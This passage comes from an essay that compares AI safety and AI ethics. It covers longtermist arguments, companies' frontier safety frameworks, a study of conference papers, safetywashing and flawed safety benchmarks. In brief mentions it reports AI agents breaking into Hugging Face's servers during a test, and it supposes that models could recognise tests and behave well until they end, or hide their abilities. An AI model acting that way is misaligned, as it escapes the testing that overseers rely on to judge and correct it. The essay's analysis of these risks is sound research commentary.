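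The same arithmetic can also be used to argue against developing AI. If a new model raises the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and no chatbot does enough good to make up for that. Yudkowsky, one of the people Gebru and Torres criticise most, wants governments to halt AI research indefinitely. The arithmetic justifies a company's work only if its managers believe that humanity is safer with them building AGI than with nobody building it, or with a rival doing so first. Outsiders can question that belief, and a forum interested in accountability should begin by doing so.

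Companies have rarely needed longtermist calculations to claim that their work benefits humanity. When Time asked OpenAI about its Kenyan labellers, the company mentioned benefits to humanity but did not quantify them or mention future generations.

### Longtermist replies

Longtermists say that their critics treat a rule of thumb as an absolute rule. Bostrom called his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe "not a principle of absolute validity", because people have other moral ends. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are right but argues that they don't apply to newer longtermists such as Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Some of the criticism still applies, because in a 2019 working paper that Gebru and Torres quote, Greaves and MacAskill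 suggested that people judging an action could often begin by ignoring its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), explains that people in these movements respond to such conclusions by "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point. Someone who seems to have proved that genocide is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to decide where to stop, and that people change the subject when asked how they decided.

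A moral limit of this kind rules out atrocities, but the harms in dispute are mostly less dramatic. Leaving Kenyan labellers on $2 an hour doesn't violate a ban on killing, nor does testing a model for help with biological weapons before testing it in Tigrinya. Longtermist priorities are more likely to result in neglect, which a rule against harming people does little to prevent. Brennan's better answer is that big effective altruist funders spread their money between present and future people, since the best opportunities in any one field run out. That is a fair description of some charities, but not of AI companies, which don't divide their budgets that way.

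Another reply, from Brennan, is that philosophers in these movements treat arguments based on tiny chances of enormous gains as paradoxes to solve. Brennan says people who devote their careers to AI do so because they expect dangerous AI within decades, and that nobody does so because of a one-in-a-billion risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the calculation for a different reason. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because the people making them fail to distinguish the risk in a single century from the risk over all the centuries to come. If the risk stays at 10% a century, the low end of the range that Bostrom called typical for this century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries. The future would then hold about 10<sup>10</sup> lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion a century, and cutting this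 century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million. To reach the larger number, a longtermist has to expect the risk to fall almost to zero soon. Some hope that a well-designed AGI would make this happen, so their estimate depends on the product the companies want to build.

The strongest reply to Gebru and Torres concerns only people alive today. There are more than 8 billion of them, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean an expected toll of over 80 million deaths. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the Effective Altruism movement, also discusses future generations, but its basic advice, "our first priority should be to survive", would make sense to someone who cared only about the living. People can therefore fear AI without being longtermists, and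 refuting longtermism would not make their fear unreasonable, though they do need evidence that the risk is anywhere near 1%.

### From ancestry to motive

An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, or why somebody holds it now. Galton also developed regression, which researchers routinely use to detect racial discrimination, and his support for eugenics doesn't invalidate their findings. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes a similar objection to the acronym, that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with worse ones. Another post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of a secular religion to early and mid-twentieth-century disputes about determinism and Christian hopes for a golden age on Earth. If this ancestry doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, then a eugenic ancestry doesn't show that Anthropic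 is wrong either.

The origins of this language can still be evidence about motive if people still hold the old beliefs and act on them when money would not explain it. DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 had nothing to sell, and much of their early support came from people who already believed in AGI. Gebru and Torres explain this period well, but they are less convincing about the years after ChatGPT, when Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to an agreement between the two companies that defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. Investors can want those profits without believing in a posthuman future, and Chinese companies with no known ties to Californian transhumanists or Oxford philosophers are building the same kind of system.

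The genealogy fits the companies' warnings about extinction better than their promises to benefit humanity. Bostrom defined "existential risk" in 2002, and his circle spent years making the idea respectable before OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". The promise to benefit humanity is much older. In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel left his fortune to reward people who had conferred the greatest benefit on humankind, and companies and charities have used similar language since.

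This history is also in tension with the charge of deliberate evasion. Torres writes that the AGI race began to fulfil a "cosmic mission of realizing utopia", which suggests that the people pursuing it are sincere. The more this history explains why executives talk about saving humanity, the less reason there is to think they do so to escape regulation. Gebru and Torres could answer that sincere believers also find their beliefs convenient and may be especially impatient with outside scrutiny. That is plausible, but it is stronger evidence that the language helps executives evade accountability than that they intend it to.

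### Brennan, Hughes and Sennesh

Writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to Effective Altruism, Brennan still concedes more than most defenders do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant, and agrees that the acronym can help an outsider notice what they have in common.

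The objection is that Torres infers a single creed from shared assumptions. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism or colonising space. According to *TESCREAL* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", although cosmists would be his allies under Gebru and Torres's theory.

Gebru and Torres allow for this in the 2024 paper, where they say that the ideologies drive the AGI race even though many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to them. They are therefore not accusing every engineer of eugenics. But if an executive can repeat the language without holding the beliefs, we can learn little about that executive's motives from the history of the beliefs. Torres, who once gave talks at longtermist institutes, has moved towards the bolder version. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*,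 Torres prefers the word "TESCREALism" to "longtermism" because it better captures the array of overlapping ideas, and the encyclopedia entry treats the seven ideologies as one movement with a philosophy "at its core". Brennan's objection applies more strongly to these later statements than to the paper.

Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan argues that a longtermist who thought AI harmless would therefore want drastic action on climate, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Brennan's argument is persuasive about priorities among distant risks, but it doesn't explain why a company's account of its safety should leave out harms that have already happened.

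In the essay's harshest passages, Brennan accuses Torres of rejecting technology altogether, citing a call to "slow down or completely halt" innovation, and points out that premature babies depend on ventilators. Even if this is fair to Torres, it does not apply to Gebru, who says she wants to build more specialised tools instead. Brennan also never discusses whether safety language helps companies avoid accountability, so the essay does not rebut that part of the 2024 paper.

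James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise the acronym TESCREAL from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports transhumanist technology and wants governments to share its benefits widely. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, they called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory in a June 2023 article and said it lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Gebru and Torres had already popularised the term but did not publish their full paper until April 2024, so the article could not address all their evidence. Hughes and Sennesh were still criticising the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

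"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the grants, investments and friendships that Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public and don't depend on a secret plan. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that the movements contradict one another. Extropians trusted free markets over governments, while Yudkowsky wants an international treaty backed by military force. Hughes himself is an egalitarian transhumanist, which is awkward for a theory that ties transhumanism to a hierarchy of human worth. Movements this divided are unlikely to give companies a common motive, though they can give them a common vocabulary.

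### Testing a system with no defined use

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on this history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want developers to build systems for specific jobs, such as detecting one crop disease, where an engineer can define success and failure in advance.

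One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among many other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as eating crushed glass. The episode supports their complaint about vague purposes, but it also shows that testing works, since members of the public found the faults in three days and Meta could have found them before the release.

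A general model can be tested one use at a time. The tester picks a task, decides who will use the model and what would count as a failure, and measures how often the model fails. The studies of medical questions in Swahili and of job applications under different names did this. Such tests can show that a model is good enough for a particular task, so the unqualified claim that general systems are untestable is wrong.

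Nobody can test every use of a chatbot. Even 100 jobs, 50 languages and 20 groups of people produce 100,000 combinations, and a good result in one may not carry over to another, as Karvonen and Marks found with hiring. Similarly, American regulators approve a drug for named conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others on weaker evidence. A chatbot on general release has no list of approved uses, so almost everything people do with it resembles taking a drug for an unapproved condition.

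Companies are easier to hold accountable when they specify what a model is for. If a company says its model is fit to translate discharge notes into Amharic, a regulator can check the claim and an injured patient can cite it. If the company says the model is for everything and warns users to verify its answers, a hospital that adopts it has to do the testing, usually without seeing the training data. Companies could keep offering general models and still be more accountable by publishing the uses they have tested and accepting responsibility for those. They could also block dangerous uses they have not tested.

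Developers can test for some dangers without knowing how a model will be used, for example by checking whether it gives real help with making a biological weapon. But some researchers who fear extinction also have doubts about testing. In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others argued that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A capable enough agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, or do damage during it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were undergoing a test at the time. Although Bengio signed the pause letter that Gebru attacked, the two camps reach similar conclusions about testing, for different reasons.

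Some researchers support well-defined goals without relying on the eugenics argument. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), which Gebru's former colleague Margaret Mitchell co-wrote, argues that the field should set specific engineering goals because researchers can't agree on what AGI is or what risks it brings. Bender (2026) makes the related point that, because the word "AI" covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation and chatbots, a company can use it to claim credit for what a specialised system achieved while selling a general one.

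A narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe, however. The hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs was designed only to predict costs, and it did that well. Its narrow purpose did help Obermeyer and colleagues find the fault, because they could compare the costs it predicted with the needs hospitals wanted to know about.

Specialised systems are also not always better for people with few resources. In the *HealMed* tests, the large general models far outperformed the specialised medical ones in Swahili and Zulu. A clinic in Durban that followed Gebru and Torres's advice today might get a tool that is easier to hold to a standard but worse at answering patients' questions.

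## Which harms companies and researchers count as safety problems

A company that tests its model one use at a time still has to decide which failures are serious enough to delay a release. Most leading developers have published their answer in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks would require a company to act if its model could help a novice build a biological weapon, but few would require anything if the model rejected qualified Black job applicants.

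### How frontier safety frameworks work

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to the research organisation's overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research centre GovAI on the latest version of Anthropic's policy.

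The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe them in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The usual procedure is:

1. The company chooses a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out how a model could contribute to it.

2. It sets a capability threshold, for example that the model could meaningfully help a novice create and use such a weapon.

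3. It tests the model, usually before release. Some companies also set a lower alert level, so that a model doesn't pass the threshold unnoticed between tests.

4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model, limits on who can use it and real-time monitoring. At the highest levels it may promise to withhold the model or stop developing it.

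5. It assesses how much risk remains.

In 2025 several companies added the safeguards for these dangers as a precaution, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

The frameworks differ in the risks they cover. These are five of the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, some of which the companies have since updated:

| Company | Risks covered | Response at the higher levels |
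|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Add safeguards at "High"; halt development at "Critical" until safeguards are good enough |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Don't release at "High"; stop development at "Critical" |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Stronger safeguards for scenarios such as terrorism |
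| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | An independent committee must approve the model |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use, including illegal discrimination | Extra precautions suited to the customer's use |

xAI set its thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities. A score on a weapons test would not have warned the company that users could get Grok to undress women in photographs.

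### Why discrimination rarely triggers a safeguard

Companies wrote most of these frameworks to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic (2026) describes the third version of its policy as the voluntary framework it uses to "mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". A hiring model that shifts a candidate's chances by one to three percentage points is not a catastrophe in this sense, even if it affects millions of people.

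The if-then form also suits dangers that appear once a model becomes capable enough. A model needs advanced scientific capabilities before it can help anyone build a weapon, but even very simple software can discriminate, as the American hospital algorithm did. The harm a biased model does also depends on how customers use it, which its developer may not know.

Companies may also deal with bias outside these frameworks. Microsoft, for example, releases models with a low or medium risk rating under a separate Responsible AI Program. A company whose framework omits discrimination may therefore still test for it, but it has not promised, in the document where it makes its most serious promises, to hold a model back because of the results.

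A trigger for discrimination would not be hard to write. American employment regulators have used one, the four-fifths rule, since 1978. They compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each group, and treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer picks 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 35 / 50 = 70%, which is below the threshold. A developer could test its model as a CV screener in the same way and bar customers from using it for hiring until the ratio improved. One test would not be enough, since Karvonen and Marks found that the direction of a model's bias can change with the wording of the prompt, but one test is not enough for other dangers either.

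The thresholds for weapons are often vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks from five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Discrimination is one of the easier harms to quantify, so companies can't have left it out because it was too hard to measure.

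GovAI notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. By choosing which harms to count as safety problems and which to leave out, companies can therefore shape what regulators later ask them about.

### Nvidia and Cohere

The chipmaker Nvidia also develops AI models, and its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards that frontier models might present. Silva and Oduro, who reviewed the frameworks for *Whose Safety?*, write that discrimination leads to a mandatory review by an ethics committee at Nvidia. The framework doesn't quite support this. Nvidia scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three scores counts. A model that scores 5 needs the approval of an independent committee, such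 as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. Any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5, whether or not it discriminates, and the published criteria don't raise a narrower model's score for discrimination.

Discrimination comes in at the next stage, when engineers score each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The maximum score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Suppose a hiring model often rejects good applicants from one group, and the damage is permanent, hard to detect, gradual and "localized". Gradual onset and localized harm each add only 0.5, so the score is 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 15. If the same harm struck suddenly and at random, it would score 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 48. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard hurts or how badly. It suits a mechanical failure better than a slow injustice to a particular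 group. Simkin and colleagues also say that Nvidia was not developing frontier models at the time, so its strictest rules had little to apply to.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, counts harm from ordinary use as a safety problem, as well as harm from misuse. Announcing its framework, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face. Cohere has a commercial reason for this, because its customers are employers, and job applicants can sue an employer that discriminates. However, many customers want to run the models on their own computers. Cohere (2025) says in the framework that it has no access to customers' data in fully private deployments, so it could not see whether a model had begun to discriminate there. Bengio and colleagues also list Cohere's precautions, and none of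 them sets a level of discrimination at which it must withhold a model.

### Official definitions

Governments have also disagreed about which harms AI safety covers. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety problems. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. Victor Zhenyi Wang points out that a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can work on together without agreeing on what it is.

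The British government moved towards the narrower meaning in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name is at least more accurate, because people are less likely to assume that a security institute has checked whether a model treats them fairly.

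A year later the *International AI Safety Report* also became narrower. Its 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its range of safety problems, which includes sexual images made without consent, unreliable systems and lost jobs, is still broader than that of most companies' frameworks. Bengio, who chairs the report, writes in its foreword that the narrower scope lets it complement other work, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

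Neither Bengio nor the British government had a model of its own to protect, so these decisions are poor evidence that companies narrowed the term "safety" to escape scrutiny. The decisions could still help companies, because a developer that passes a government's safety tests can advertise the result, and few customers will know that the tests did not cover discrimination.

### What *Whose Safety?* measured

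Silva and Oduro investigated whether researchers draw the same line. In the study, published in November 2026, they collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted from 2020 to 2025. They defined AI safety narrowly, as companies' frameworks do, and used language models to sort the papers in two stages:

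1. One model assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. When in doubt, it chose ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove a paper but not bring one back. This left 8,374 papers.

2. Another version of the model reread these more carefully and dropped those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. It then recorded each remaining paper's methods, whether its abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, and how it treated race.

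The second stage left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, which differed greatly:

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all accepted papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics as evidence | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

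Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as a feature of a dataset, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers across both fields that dealt substantially with race, three described racial harm in safety terms. Even the papers showing that toxicity filters penalise African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused the harm.

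Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having a model from a different company repeat the work on samples. They report Cohen's κ, which measures how much better two coders agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two models (κ) was 0.91 (almost perfect) on whether an abstract named Black communities and 0.70 (good) on whether it mentioned harm to people. It was lowest on the label that decided which papers stayed in the study. The models agreed on that label 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because most papers passed, so κ was (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. One of the researchers then examined 131 disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. Nobody checked for papers that both models had misread in the same way.

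The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the definitions produce some of the results. Silva and Oduro classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They acknowledge that this rule partly creates the separation between race and safety, and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the classes. But how often safety papers mention race, which is one of the three, does depend on them, because the model had already put most papers about racial bias outside the safety class. The vocabulary count is better evidence, since the model coded it separately from the class. However, it only shows what researchers call the harm, and "bias" may be a more exact word for it than "safety".

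The gap between 11% and 78% has a similar weakness. The coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone, or "harmful content" in general, as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could be coded as mentioning no harm to anyone. Ethics papers were classified as such because they studied harm to people and groups. A large difference was therefore almost certain, although the rules did not determine its exact size.

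A broader definition of safety would also have changed the sample. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences for another study, and counted work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation as safety. Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of the papers in that safety category as safety, and about 10% as ethics. They also read only titles and abstracts, so a paper that tested for racial bias but reported it only in the body would not count.

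None of the 91 papers in the safety class that evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness made race a substantial topic, even though that category's definition mentions biased and unfair outputs.

In the study, research on race grew along with research on safety. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose roughly fourfold, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while the total number of papers the conferences accepted roughly tripled. Specialist ethics conferences publish 55% of the papers about race but only 2.5% of all the papers. A safety engineer who reads only the proceedings of the big machine learning conferences will seldom come across the research on race.

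Safety research at these conferences does not focus on catastrophic risks either. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of that work could help prevent a catastrophe, and specialists publish much of their research on scheming and weapons elsewhere, so 1.3% is probably too low. But critics who say that safety researchers neglect present harms because they are preoccupied with extinction still need to account for the many papers on other subjects.

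### Safety tests that measure capability

Some of those papers may present improvements in capability as advances in safety, a practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define in *Safetywashing*. Several of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so this criticism comes from people who take that risk seriously.

Their method is simple enough for any company or regulator to repeat:

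1. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put each test on the same scale.

2. They found the single weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores. A model's total on this combination is its capability score.

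3. They ranked the same models on a safety test, scored so that higher means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, 0% if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

If the correlation is high, a company can improve its safety score just by training a bigger model. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They found that about half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability:

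| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions by age, sex and race | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that get round safeguards | −31% |
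| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Training a bigger model does little to improve its scores on bias tests, so a better score probably reflects work on bias. If companies wanted to show progress that didn't come just from training bigger models, discrimination would be one of the better things to report. On the tests with negative figures, more capable models did worse, which is a separate concern.

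Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported, as a safety result, a score that mainly measures reading. The score came from BBQ, a bias test whose questions invite a stereotyped answer. In BBQ's ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. Google DeepMind reported the other version, in which the text does contain the answer. BBQ's designers had included that version only for comparison, and scores on it had a 77% correlation with capability. Nvidia's framework also names BBQ as a test for discrimination, without specifying a version, and TruthfulQA as a test for misleading content.

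A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that gives fewer false answers is better for its users, whatever the cause. But the company can't honestly claim that the improvement came from special care. This matters for accountability because outsiders use such scores to judge a company's conduct, and the scores may reflect little except how much computing power it bought.

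Ren and colleagues give three causes of safetywashing: companies want good publicity, especially when regulators are watching; researchers want grants; and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. Only the first supports the charge that companies intend to mislead, and Ren and colleagues offer no internal documents to prove that charge. They call DeepMind's use of BBQ a mistake. Their correlations provide much stronger support for the claim about effect than they have for the charge of intent, at least for the models of early 2024.

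Later research suggests that newer tests have other problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether they were unsafe. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

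F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with usable results, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

The tests also ranked the models differently, though Wang, Han and colleagues ran each model only once on each test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest figure of any model. The study's AgentHarm safety score leaves out refusals, which the test records separately, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. A company that wanted a high safety score could choose a test on which its model does well. The researchers don't accuse anyone of doing this, but they recommend that anyone who reports a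 safety score also report what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested.

### The case for dividing the work

Researchers who study loss of control over AI could reply that they never promised to study racism. Every science has specialists, and earthquake engineers aren't accused of indifference to house fires. The two kinds of harm also require different skills. Someone who interviews rejected job applicants about discrimination may not be good at detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

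The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, distinguishes two technologies. Automated decision systems are relatively simple tools that predict something specific from historical data, such as hospital software that predicts costs. Frontier models are the most advanced general systems. The committee says the two differ greatly in how they can fail or be misused. Separate rules for each could be stricter and clearer than one law about "safety".

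This is a good defence of a research field or a legislature, but a weaker one of a company. A developer that tells the public its model is safe is claiming that it is safe in every respect, which an earthquake engineer doesn't claim about a building. The two technologies have also begun to merge. Employers can now ask a general chatbot to score CVs, which specialised software used to do, so the chatbot's developer needs both kinds of expertise.

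The division is also unequal inside companies if one team's findings can stop a release and another's can only go into a report. Some harms are not clearly either team's responsibility. When ethics researchers find that the safety team's toxicity filter silences speakers of African American English, someone still has to be responsible for fixing it.

### Proposals to join safety and ethics

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House office that produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in *Science* in 2023 that technical experts should not decide alone which risks count. They also argued that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system itself. Their proposal is mainly about who takes part in the decision, so it would let the residents of Southaven argue that air pollution is a safety problem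 but would not guarantee that anyone agreed.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, bases a wider definition of AI safety on a review of several hundred papers. It found that much safety research addresses practical problems with current systems, such as making them resistant to attack, which agrees with Silva and Oduro's finding that few safety papers are about catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who doubt that risk and makes them resist safety measures they might otherwise support. But practical problems do not necessarily affect marginalised people, so a field that adopted this wider definition could still ignore race.

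Roytburg and Miller treat the split as a social problem. In *Mind the Gap!* (2026), they mapped co-authorship and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, so contact between the fields depends on a few people and would suffer badly if some of them changed jobs. The cheapest remedy would be to fund more joint projects on subjects that both fields already study, such as how models work internally or how to keep humans in charge. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure, though, since researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

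The most demanding proposal comes from safety engineering. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including the company's staff, its incentives and its customers, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX was safe partly because it had worked well on a military tanker. The 737 version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. A developer relies on similar reasoning when it tests a chatbot in the laboratory and then sells it to a hospital.

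On this view, adding a discrimination threshold to the frameworks would help only a little. Kroll and colleagues say that scores for bias, like scores for alignment, measure single components and can't establish safety. They want companies to give safety staff real seniority, reward people who raise awkward objections, and investigate near misses as well as accidents. They also want companies to record who decided what, which would make it easier to identify the person or team responsible for a harm.

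Kroll and colleagues' definition is broader than the frameworks' in one respect and narrower in another. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such, and from hypothetical future inventions, partly because it draws attention away from the systems people use now. This position would exclude much of what the frameworks cover, and it has looked less reasonable since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. That incident involved a capable model and a weak test environment, so an investigator would have needed to examine both the model's capabilities, as the frameworks do, and the organisation, as Kroll and colleagues do.

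A wider definition of safety has a drawback even for the people it is supposed to help. If safety includes everything from pandemics to stereotypes, a company can make progress on whichever part is easiest and announce that its models have become safer. Ren and colleagues want to prevent this by counting something as safety research only if it achieves more than general progress would have anyway. Their rule is strict, but it still allows work on discrimination to count, and most of the bias tests they examined meet it.

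Silva and Oduro have a different worry, that readers will take their results as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms. Researchers might then reduce racism to one more automated score. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 21% of the papers that name Black communities used evidence from participants, and 19% used evidence from systems in real use. Gathering such evidence costs more than running a benchmark, and a company can't do it without asking people outside the company what its model has done to them.

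## Whether talk of human extinction draws attention from present harms

Many critics say that talk of human extinction uses up money, staff and time needed to find out what AI does to people. In June 2023, a month after the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

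People who make this distraction claim seldom explain how the distraction happens. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is an exception. Blake Richards and three other researchers argued there that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Attention is limited, and so are the money, staff and legislative time that follow it.

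2. Talk of extinction takes a share of that attention.

3. Present harms from AI lose that share. The loser is not some other subject, such as cryptocurrency or football.

4. As a result, some journalist, regulator or legislator does less about those harms.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited or that talk of extinction takes some of it. The disagreement is about who loses attention as a result. The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms bears on accountability only if some forum does less to hold AI developers to account because of it.

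Present harms can receive a smaller share of attention even as the total amount they receive grows. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 150 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of articles on present harms has nearly doubled because the newspaper expanded its coverage of AI. If a parliamentary committee only has time for ten hearings a year, however, a smaller share of those hearings means fewer hearings on present harms.

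### Ranking extinction above other harms

Critics object most to people who openly rank the harms. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. When CNN asked him about Gebru and others who had left Google before him, he said their concerns were less existentially serious than the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

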